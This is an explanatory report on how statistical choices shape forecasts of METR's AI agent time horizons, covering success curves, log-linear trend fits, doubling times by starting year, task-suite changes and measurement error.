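# How the choice of curve changes forecasts of AI agent time horizons

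## What a time-horizon forecast is made of

AI time horizons measure how long a task an AI agent can complete, with length measured by the working time a skilled person needs for the task. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, proposed the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) applied it to models released since 2019 and found that the length of task the best models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months. By extending the trend, they projected that models would reach tasks of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

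Other forecasters have since repeated the exercise with newer data and differently shaped curves, and their dates differ, by years for distant targets. Each forecast combines two statistical steps. The first estimates an agent's time horizon from its successes and failures, and the second fits a trend to the horizons of successive models. To get a date, the forecaster must also pick a target.

### From task runs to a time horizon

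In this report, "time horizon" means the 50% time horizon unless another rate is given. It is the human completion time at which a fitted curve puts the agent's chance of success at 50%. It measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The long tasks METR has in mind are coherent work, such as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them.

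The computation starts with how long people take to complete tasks. Kwa and colleagues gathered 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that ranged in length from one second to 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts (one hour and four hours average to two). For 21 tasks without usable human times, the researchers used their own estimates.

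Next, each agent attempts the same tasks, about eight times per task in the 2025 paper and six times in METR's current procedure. Every run counts as a success or a failure. If a task gives a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at the level human professionals reach.

METR then fits a success curve to each agent's results:

p = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. Each agent has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means the chance of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86 (using natural logarithms), and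 an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% chance on tasks of 2.4 hours and a 20% chance on tasks of 60 hours.

These chances are averages over tasks that differ a great deal. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed on another third, and its results varied from run to run on the rest.

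The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, so every tenfold increase in task length is an equally large step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without this assumption and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs almost linearly. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although a trend in horizons counts both tenfold increases as equal progress.

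### From time horizons to a trend

The second curve has different axes. Each model now supplies a single point, its time horizon, and the forecaster plots the points against the dates on which the developers announced the models. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log(horizon) = a + b × release date

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, with a constant doubling time of (log 2) / b. A date read off this line is a release date, when a developer would announce a model with the chosen horizon. The developer may already have had the model in-house for some time, and METR usually needs at least a week or two to measure a model once it has access.

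Writers use the word "logistic" for both curves, which causes confusion. METR's success curve is logistic, and few people object to that in principle, because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. A logistic *trend* is a much stronger proposal. It puts a ceiling on the time horizon itself, so growth looks exponential at first and then levels off. METR rejects a logistic trend, so the statement that "METR fits a logistic" does not mean that METR expects progress to stall.

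### The arrival formula

For an exponential trend the date on which the horizon reaches a target follows from one line of arithmetic:

arrival date = anchor date + doubling time × log2(target horizon / anchor horizon)

The anchor is a point on the trend whose date and horizon the forecaster takes as known. The number of doublings between the anchor and the target is the base-2 logarithm of the target horizon divided by the anchor horizon.

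Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its time horizon as about 12 hours. METR counts a working month as 167 hours, which is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every four months, the pace that press accounts of METR's chart now quote, it will reach one month after 15 months, in May 2027. At the original paper's pace of seven months per doubling, that will take almost 27 months, until April 2028.

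A forecaster who anchors to a model above or below the trend line, instead of to the line, shifts every later date by one doubling time for each factor of two between the model's horizon and the line. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, and extrapolating from there with the long-run doubling time of 207 days gives 167 hours in December 2028. The long-run line reaches 167 hours later, because o3 lay well above it. The right date depends on whether o3 was a chance outlier or the first sign of a faster trend, which can't be determined from the formula.

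Cotra, who works at METR, has described how this went wrong in practice. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra was unsure whether growth had sped up and raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours. In March Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

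### The choice of target

The 167-hour month is a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. A calendar month, counting nights and weekends, has about 730 hours. Both are called "a month", but reaching 730 hours takes 2.1 more doublings, which adds eight or nine months to a forecast at the faster pace and 15 months at the slower one. METR counts hours of human work, so 730 hours on its scale is more than four months of one person's full-time labour.

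Some targets are much longer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects to influential forecasts that as early as 2027 agents could complete tasks that would take humans years. Some forecasters use targets as long as 125 years. The table applies the arrival formula to the same anchor, a time horizon of 12 hours in early February 2026.

| Target | Hours of human work | Doublings from 12 hours | Arrival, doubling every 4 months | Arrival, doubling every 7 months |
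|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 167 | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Calendar month | 730 | 5.9 | January 2028 | July 2029 |
| Working year | 2,000 | 7.4 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| 125 working years | 250,000 | 14.3 | November 2030 | June 2034 |

The gap between the two columns grows from 11 months in the first row to three and a half years in the last only because the doubling time is multiplied by more doublings.

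The kind of worker a target is based on matters as much as the number of hours in it. METR's human times come from people who are new to the task, like a freelancer or a new hire. When Kwa and colleagues timed people making real changes to METR's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. That is a difference of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which is more than the difference between a working month and a calendar month. An agent that can do tasks that take a contractor a month may only be able to do tasks that take a maintainer a few days.

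Naam makes a related criticism using data that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own research work. At 80% success, METR-style horizons inferred from the models' general benchmark scores were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI observed internally and 41 times longer than Google's. Taken at face value, this is a gap of about five doublings. Some of it may come from whose hours the companies counted and some from the messiness of real work, but a single ratio cannot separate the two. Either way, a forecast date for "month-long tasks" applies to tasks like those in METR's suite, which favours self-contained work that a program can check.

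### What the suites can measure

A task suite can measure an agent's horizon only if it contains tasks the agent fails. METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks, of which 14 took people eight hours or more. That was ample for GPT-2, the 2019 model with a horizon of two seconds, and still workable for o3. Once models had horizons of several hours, most of the suite was easy for them and the 50% point depended on a handful of tasks.

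In January 2026 METR released a revised task suite, TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228, and raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the other times are estimates. The new suite also changed the estimated time horizons of existing models. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a GPT-4 version from late 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, which made growth since 2023 look faster. The new figures mostly fell inside the old confidence intervals, but a forecaster who combines points from both suites is mixing two slightly different quantities.

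Even with the extra tasks, the suite soon neared the limit of what it could measure. None of its roughly 230 tasks takes more than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and Cotra called the benchmark "nearly saturated" in March. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its upper end was more than twice the length of the longest task. On May 8, 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it put a warning on the chart: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The worked case above starts just under 16 hours, and every target in the table is far beyond that.

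On November 20, 2026, METR published an updated set of measurements, called TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did poorly on some of the open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

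The newest frontier value is about one working week, or 40 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes this figure from the technology news site The Information, which named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models at that level and gave a doubling time of 3.6 months. By this reporting, no model has reached 167 hours, which is about two doublings away. The 40-hour figure is rounded and secondhand, and most of the human times behind it are estimates. Still, a trend that passed 12 hours in early February 2026 and doubled every seven months would not reach 40 hours until February 2027. If the two suites are roughly comparable, the frontier got there at least two and a half months earlier.

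### Where the doubt comes in

A forecast has several sources of uncertainty, some much easier to handle than others. The first is measurement error. A horizon of one working month was five doublings away if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, but only 1.3 doublings away if it was 66 hours. These errors partly cancel in a trend, because a suite that is too easy raises every model's measured horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that the horizons changed considerably while the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

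Even if the horizons were exact, the forecaster would still have to estimate a doubling time from a dozen or two scattered points. The original estimate of 207 days had a 95% interval of 166 to 240. This is parameter uncertainty, or doubt about the numbers in a curve whose shape the forecaster takes as given, and statistical software routinely reports it. Over the 3.8 doublings of the worked case, that interval puts a little over nine months between the earliest and latest forecast dates.

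Model uncertainty is doubt about the shape of the curve. If the first doubling takes four months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the forecast reaches a working month after 13 months instead of 15, a difference that noise in the data could easily hide. It reaches the 125-year target after 31 months instead of 57. An interval computed by assuming a straight line leaves out this possibility, however wide it is.

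The world can also change in ways that past trends don't reflect. A shortage of computing power could slow progress. AI systems could also speed up the research that produces their successors, and Newsroom America mentions a November 2026 METR study which found that they may already have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. A curve fitted to past horizons projects such a change forward only to the extent that it has already affected the data. Forecasters have to use judgment to account for the rest.

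## Preparing the measurements and their errors

Before fitting a trend, a forecaster decides which models to plot, which version of the task suite to take their horizons from, and how much error to expect in each point. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor moves the forecast by a few months without changing the trend's slope. If the error grows as models improve, the slope changes too, and the forecast can move by most of a year even when the target is a horizon of only one working month.

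### Which models, and which suite

METR fits its trend only to frontier models, meaning models whose horizon exceeded that of every earlier model. The measurements are too imprecise to show the differences this rule depends on. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, the first author of the 2025 paper, wrote that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier, 10% above the previous best or 20% above. When two companies release equally capable models, the one that happened to do better on the suite is more likely to count as a record, so the horizons of record-setting models tend to be overestimated. This bias is largest for the newest models, whose errors are largest.

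METR doesn't measure every release, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. In the summer of 2026 it still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If one of them would have set a record, that level of ability first appears on the chart with a later model, and the trend is too low at that point.

The LessWrong user shash42 reached a harsher conclusion in *How to game the METR plot* (2025), arguing that the constant doubling time appears "almost tautologically". In this account, METR adds models when it expects them to push the frontier, developers train towards the kind of task METR uses, and a logistic success curve then turns each extra solved task into another step along the trend line. Although the claim about training is harder to dismiss, the claim about the success curve is wrong because METR computes a horizon without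 using the model's release date, as Drew Nguyen and Fithian point out. The curve therefore cannot force the horizons to follow a trend over time. A commenter on the post added that many other success curves produce the same exponential trend.

The main danger with the suite is mixing horizons measured on different versions of it. The move from TH1 to TH1.1 alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 0.6 doublings. A forecaster who took an older model's horizon from TH1 and GPT-5's from TH1.1 would count that increase as progress.

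Some mixing is unavoidable in a trend that goes back to 2019, because METR did not re-measure models from before 2023 on TH1.1. METR (2026) joined the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones. The resulting doubling time was 196 days, the same as with TH1 alone, even though TH1.1 shows faster growth since 2023. Splicing does little harm at the early end. Kwa notes that the slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Splicing is riskier at the recent end, where a forecaster may now want to add points from TH2 and where capabilities "are getting harder to measure", to quote the title of Kinniment and colleagues.

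### The interval around each horizon

METR estimates the error in a horizon by bootstrapping, or re-estimating the horizon on many random resamples of the data. For each resample, METR randomly draws task families (groups of similar tasks, of which TH1.1 has about 80), then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the success curve. The central 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

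For Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa could not tell whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Intervals for earlier models typically extended a factor of two in each direction, or two doublings in total, while these two each span about three and a half. If a forecaster extended a trend from Opus 4.6 alone, with a doubling time of four months, the forecast date for reaching any given horizon would span more than 14 months.

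Both intervals are lopsided. For Opus 4.6, the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower end is less than half of it. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so it provides no data to constrain the success curve beyond that length.

Narrowing the interval requires more tasks, because running the agents more often on the same tasks would barely help. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated runs on a task were independent draws from the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. An agent usually either can do a task or can't, so an eighth run adds little information.

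There are few long tasks, so a single one can change a model's horizon a lot. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR recomputed the horizons using only its private tasks, which make up roughly 85% of the total. Most models' horizons moved by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing public machine-learning research tasks in a collection called RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts on four of these tasks, while Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The note suggests that the drop merely illustrates how far a handful of tasks can move a horizon.

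METR fits its trend line to the estimated horizons by ordinary least squares, as Jonas Moss (2026) describes in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. This method gives a horizon uncertain by a factor of two the same weight as one uncertain by a factor of five. The newest point is usually the least certain, but it has the most influence on the slope because it is at the end of the line.

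### An error that every model shares

Suppose that every measured horizon is k times the true one. Then for every model

log2(measured horizon) = log2(true horizon) + log2(k)

On a logarithmic chart all the points move up by the same distance, so the slope and the doubling time stay the same. The trend reaches any target too early, by the time it takes to cover that distance:

shift in arrival date = doubling time × log2(k)

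If k is below 1, the logarithm is negative and the trend reaches the target too late. Even a tenfold error shifts the date by only 3.3 doublings, which is 13 months at a four-month doubling time and 23 months at a seven-month one.

Models share much of the error in their time horizons, because they all face the same tasks and METR uses the same human times for all of them. In METR's success curve, an agent's chance of success depends only on the ratio of its horizon h to the task's human time t. If every human time is 25% too long, the fit makes every model's horizon 25% too long and leaves β unchanged. An easy suite also lengthens every horizon by roughly the same factor. Kwa therefore considers comparisons between models a bit more reliable than their separate intervals suggest.

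Several of METR's conventions could introduce an error like this. METR averages human times with the geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean would make them about 25% longer. METR also leaves out failed attempts, reasoning that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but an attempt abandoned after five hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. The people METR timed were also slower than top engineers would be, so timing faster people would have shortened every horizon.

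In November 2026 ErnestScribbler quantified some of these by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and the trend. This widened the intervals around individual horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The table converts these changes into arrival dates using the rule above.

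| Change in the human times | Effect on all horizons | Shift, doubling every 4 months | Shift, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic instead of geometric mean | up about 25% | 1.3 months | 2.3 months |
| Counting failed attempts | up 28% to 47% | 1.4 to 2.2 months | 2.5 to 3.9 months |
| Systematic error the size of the spread between people | up or down by a factor of 2.3 | 4.8 months | 8.4 months |

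These shifts are the same for every target, but an error in the doubling time shifts the forecast dates of more distant targets by more. Starting from a 12-hour horizon with a four-month doubling time, a 10% error, which is ErnestScribbler's upper limit, shifts the date for a one-working-month horizon by a month and a half and the date for the 125-year target by almost six months.

### An error that grows with capability

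The rule fails when k differs between models. For example, the human times might be right for the shortest tasks but increasingly too long for longer ones, reaching double the true time for the longest. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings, which this error would stretch to 14.3. If the error grew evenly across that range, the trend would be only about 7% too steep. Kwa makes a similar argument for trusting the doubling time. But an error confined to the long tasks would fall entirely within the last few doublings and look like acceleration. METR has mostly estimated the lengths of those tasks without timing anyone. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR could therefore be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

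METR found an error in its own code that affected strong and weak models differently. Until March 3, 2026, the program that fitted the success curves included a regularisation term, a penalty on β² that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. It made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds on most of the suite, so its data lie mainly on tasks shorter than its horizon, and a shallower curve through those data crosses 50% at a longer task length. A weak model's data lie mainly on tasks longer than its horizon, so the shallower curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The error therefore raised recent horizons and tended to lower the earliest ones, which made growth look too fast. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

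The logistic success curve has a similar effect even without the penalty. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. Maximum likelihood fitting minimizes a total loss, to which each failure adds the negative natural logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. A failure adds 0.7 if the curve predicted 50% success and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. Flattening the curve reduces these large losses but moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was strictly better.

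METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the success curve, including curves with thicker tails, a curve that never rises above 99.5% and a plain rolling average. Across these fits, Opus 4.6's horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, and most other models' by less. To compare the fits, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and used each fit to predict every model's results on that family. The best predictor was a logistic curve with a single slope β for all models, which puts Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over eight hours. Nguyen and Fithian also found that this shared-slope curve beat METR's standard curve on all but one of their 12 measures.

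The note's author was least sure about noise in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Some tasks are among the longest only because their lengths were overestimated, so the longest tasks as a group are probably shorter than their listed lengths. This error raises the measured time horizons only of models that can do such tasks.

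To estimate the size of the effect, METR used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). It added random noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizon for models before Opus 4.5, but lowered it by 36% for Opus 4.6, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is shaky, and METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. A cruder check, capping all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%. Still, applying SIMEX to the shared-slope curve gave 7 hours 51 minutes, so two quite different success curves nearly agree after the correction.

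The effect of a 36% error on a forecast depends on whether earlier models share it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and METR's January 2026 estimate of its horizon on TH1.1, made before the regularisation fix, was 214 minutes. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours in early February 2026 is 1.75 doublings higher, or one doubling every 3.4 months. At that pace, the horizon reaches 167 hours in March 2027. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes and GPT-5's estimate is right, the horizon doubled only 1.1 times, or once every 5.5 months or so, and reaches 167 hours in February 2028. If both estimates were too high by the same proportion, correcting them would move the date by only about two months. A real trend is fitted to more than two points, which reduces the influence of the last one. In this two-point comparison, however, correcting Opus 4.6's estimate alone removes more than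 half of the apparent speed-up from the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months.

This type of error can also make progress look too slow. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, who finish sooner, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the trend would understate recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened and has asked METR for the data, but thinks this bias could change the doubling time.

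Training could bend the trend the other way. Developers train models extensively on tasks that a program can grade, and METR's original tasks are of that type. Kwa concedes that it is hard to write such tasks without overestimating real-world performance. A constant gap between performance on the suite and on real work would be a shared error and would only delay the forecast. If the gap widens as developers do more of this training, horizons on the suite grow faster than the abilities people want to forecast. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. That comparison covers only one date, so it doesn't show whether the gap is widening.

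### The unit of difficulty

Even with perfect human times, whether a trend is straight depends partly on the unit. To let difficulty rise unevenly with the logarithm of human time, Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, which they called f and estimated from the data:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log2 t)

Here α is the ability of one AI, and β and f are the same for all AIs. In a fuller version, they also let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. This version uses item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised tests, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Both versions predicted results on held-out task families better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 of their measures, though for most individual AIs the advantage was too small to distinguish from noise.

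Outside the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, f is close to a straight line. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of their new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are almost the same, so their horizons hardly change.

An AI's 50% horizon is the task length h at which β × f(log2 h) equals its ability α, so the shape of f changes what a straight trend means. If ability rises at a steady rate, the horizon's doubling time is proportional to the steepness of f. A small gain in ability carries the horizon through several doublings where f is flat but only a fraction of one where f is steep. Steady progress in ability would therefore have produced a sudden jump in horizons somewhere between two and 30 minutes.

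METR's chart shows no such jump, and Nguyen and Fithian offer an explanation. Their ability estimates, rescaled to METR's axis, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than their own horizons do. So METR's straight line may be a line in ability, with hour labels that are somewhat wrong in the flat stretch. A forecaster can reasonably prefer to extend the trend in ability, since progress in it has been so regular. But to convert a future ability into "a month of human work", the forecaster needs f at 167 hours, and the suite's tasks stop at 30 hours.

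Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why f should stay straight for longer tasks. Going from a horizon of 30 hours to 167 hours takes 2.5 doublings, or ten months if the horizon doubles every four months and f continues as before. With AI ability improving at the same rate, it takes five months if f is half as steep in that range and 20 months if f is twice as steep.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling. Either claim needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements, as degrees Celsius mark equal differences in temperature, and Lewis holds that no measure of AI capability has this property. That is too pessimistic for someone who only wants to know when a model will do half of a well-defined set of 167-hour tasks, because that date doesn't depend on the scale. The objection does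 count against treating a straight line in log human time as the natural default and any bend as a departure from it. A slight upward bend in the latest points could come from faster progress, overestimated human times for long tasks, or another flat stretch in f, and it was hard to tell from a straight line in Moss's comparison of trend shapes.

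## Fitting a straight line and choosing where it starts

The simplest trend curve is a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons. Forecasters who fit one get different answers, mostly because they start the line in different years. METR's published doubling times range from 89 to 207 days, depending on the starting year and the version of the task suite. A 12-hour horizon would grow to one working month in 11 months at the shortest doubling time and in 26 months at the longest.

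### Least squares on a logarithmic scale

Let t be a model's release date in years and y the base-2 logarithm of its horizon. Ordinary least squares chooses the intercept a and the slope b that minimise

Σ (y − a − b × t)²

This is the sum, over all the models, of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope that minimises it is

b = Σ (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are averages over the models. With base-2 logarithms, b is the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time is 365 / b days. The 207 days that Kwa and colleagues reported correspond to 1.76 doublings per year.

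The logarithm is needed because errors in horizons grow with the horizons. Overestimating by a factor of two means an error of two seconds for GPT-2 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 21,600 times as large. Squaring the errors raises the ratio to about 470 million. If a forecaster fitted an exponential curve to horizons in minutes, the newest two or three models would almost entirely determine it. The curve could miss every model from before 2024 by a factor of ten with little effect on the total squared error. On the logarithmic scale, the two-second and 12-hour errors are both one doubling and count equally. This suits the measurements, since METR's intervals for most models run from about half to about twice the estimate, whether the estimate is in seconds or hours.

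The interval for Opus 4.6 is about three and a half doublings wide, compared with about two for a typical model. Weighted least squares gives less precise measurements less influence by dividing each squared distance from the line by the variance of the measurement. If errors were independent between models, Opus 4.6 would get about a third of the weight of a typical model. Kwa and colleagues tried weighting and found that it hardly changed the slope, but their data ended with o3, which came out ten months before Opus 4.6.

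They also reported that the straight line explained at least 96% of the variance in the logarithms of the horizons (R² ≥ 0.96). This is weaker evidence for a constant doubling time than it may seem, because R² compares the scatter around the line with the total spread of the points, and the horizon grew by almost 12 doublings from GPT-2 to o3. With that much spread, six of the 12 frontier models could miss the line by a whole doubling and R² would still be about 0.96. A change of pace in the last two years could easily go unnoticed among misses of that size.

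### Doubling times by starting year

The table lists the published estimates. The months column gives the result of the arrival formula for the same anchor as before, a 12-hour horizon in early February 2026, and a target of 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away.

| Release dates of the models | Suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Months from 12 to 167 hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
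| 2019 to April 2025 | TH1 | 207 days | 166–240 | 26 | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2019 to November 2025 | TH1 | 196 days | 162–223 | 24 | METR |
| 2023 to November 2025 | TH1 | 165 days | 129–211 | 21 | METR |
| 2023 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 | 16 | METR |
| 2024 only | TH1 | 143 days | none given | 18 | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 to November 2025 | TH1 | 109 days | none given | 14 | METR |
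| 2024 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 89 days | none given | 11 | METR |
| November 2026 update | TH2 | 3.6 months (110 days) | none given | 14 | Faisal, citing The Information |

Later starting years give shorter doubling times on both suites. Changing the suite also shortens the estimate, from 165 to 131 days when both fits start in 2023. METR noted that 131 days falls inside the interval for the old estimate, but also that this interval shows how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks. It concluded that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so a slightly different trend. Averaging the figures from the two suites therefore does not give a better estimate of either trend.

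The 3.6-month doubling time is hard to use without its starting year and interval. It lies between METR's TH1.1 estimates for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. Recent growth may have been even faster than this if the estimate covers a long period, but if it covers only 2026, growth has been slower than in the two years before.

Giving every trend the same anchor isolates the effect of the slope but understates the effect of the starting year, because a line that starts in 2019 also runs below the newest models. Kwa and colleagues' line through all their models reached 167 hours around mid-2029. When they used only the 2024–2025 models, they put a 50% probability on reaching it in late 2026 or 2027. Changing the starting year moved that forecast by about two years, while the first and last rows of the table differ by one year.

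### What the old models contribute

METR's early analysis used only tasks of a minute or longer. GPT-3 completed none of them, so the trend covered only models from 2023 on. The time horizon doubled about every six months, with wide error bars, or about every three months when only the 2024 models were included. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the trend was too unstable to extrapolate. They built a set of 66 tasks lasting seconds, which let them measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the trend back to 2019. Across all the models, the time horizon doubled every 207 days. On the longer tasks alone, it doubled every 172 days from 2023 on, and the difference was within the margin of error.

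The standard error of the slope explains why three old models helped so much:

SE(b) = s / √( Σ (t − t̄)² )

Here s is the typical scatter of the points around the line, in doublings. The sum under the root grows with the number of models, but faster with the distance between their dates. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the three models from before 2023 account for roughly 70% of that sum. When releases are evenly spaced, the standard error shrinks with the length of the window to the power 1.5, so halving the window makes the error about 2.8 times larger.

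Suppose the true pace is three doublings a year (one every 122 days), a new frontier model appears every three months, and horizons scatter around the line by 0.3 doublings, or about 23%. The table shows what a forecaster would learn from windows of different lengths.

| Length of window | Models | Standard error, doublings per year | 95% interval for the doubling time | Months from 12 to 167 hours |
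|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 25 | 0.03 | 119–125 days | 15–16 |
| 3 years | 13 | 0.09 | 114–130 days | 14–16 |
| 2 years | 9 | 0.15 | 109–139 days | 14–17 |
| 1 year | 5 | 0.38 | 87–204 days | 11–25 |

Doubling the scatter would double every standard error, and with one year of data the forecaster could not distinguish the original seven-month doubling time from a three-month one.

METR's intervals widen in the same way. Converted into doublings per year, its TH1 interval implies a standard error of 0.16 for all years and 0.28 from 2023 on. These figures come from resampling tasks and runs but not models, so they leave out the chance that a company happened to release a strong model in a particular month. Kwa and colleagues resampled the models separately when they tested how far their one-month forecast would move.

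Estimates of the doubling time in a single year have varied about as much as expected from the table. For 2024, Kwa and colleagues estimated 143 days on the full suite and about three months without the very short tasks. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024 and about 135 for the first months of 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 essay that used the TH1.1 figures and the later 2025 releases, gave about three months for 2025. The newer releases and the new suite both affected the change from the August estimate, but there are too few models to tell how much each contributed.

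Including old data makes the estimate more precise only if the pace has stayed the same. If the doubling time in the six-year window above was 207 days for the first four years and 122 days for the last two, a straight line through all 25 models gives a doubling time of about 174 days. The last two years get only about a quarter of the weight, because the older models at the other end of the window also affect the slope. Starting from a 12-hour time horizon, the line reaches one month after almost 22 months, but at the current pace it would take 15. The narrow interval in the table's first row assumes a single pace throughout, so it would not reflect this error.

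A line that starts later still depends on a few points. In a window that opens in 2023, the earliest points are two versions of GPT-4. Points at the edge of a window influence the slope most, so the drop in the GPT-4 horizons on TH1.1 explains part of the faster trend on that suite. In the 2019 window, the earliest point is GPT-2, which METR's agent software cannot run. METR scored it zero on every longer task, reasoning that the far stronger GPT-3 also scored zero.

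Least squares weights each model equally, so a year with many releases affects the fitted line more than a year with few. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested for this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by repeating its analysis with only record-setting models, with only the main numbered releases of three companies, and with daily values between releases. Its broad conclusions stayed the same.

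### A line with a break in it

A broken line lets the forecaster keep the old models without assuming a single pace:

log2(horizon) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The horizon doubles b times a year before the break at date τ, when the last term is zero, and b + c times a year after it. This requires estimating four numbers instead of two. Models released before the break no longer directly influence the slope after it, but they fix the height of the line at the break, so including them makes the estimate of the later slope somewhat more precise.

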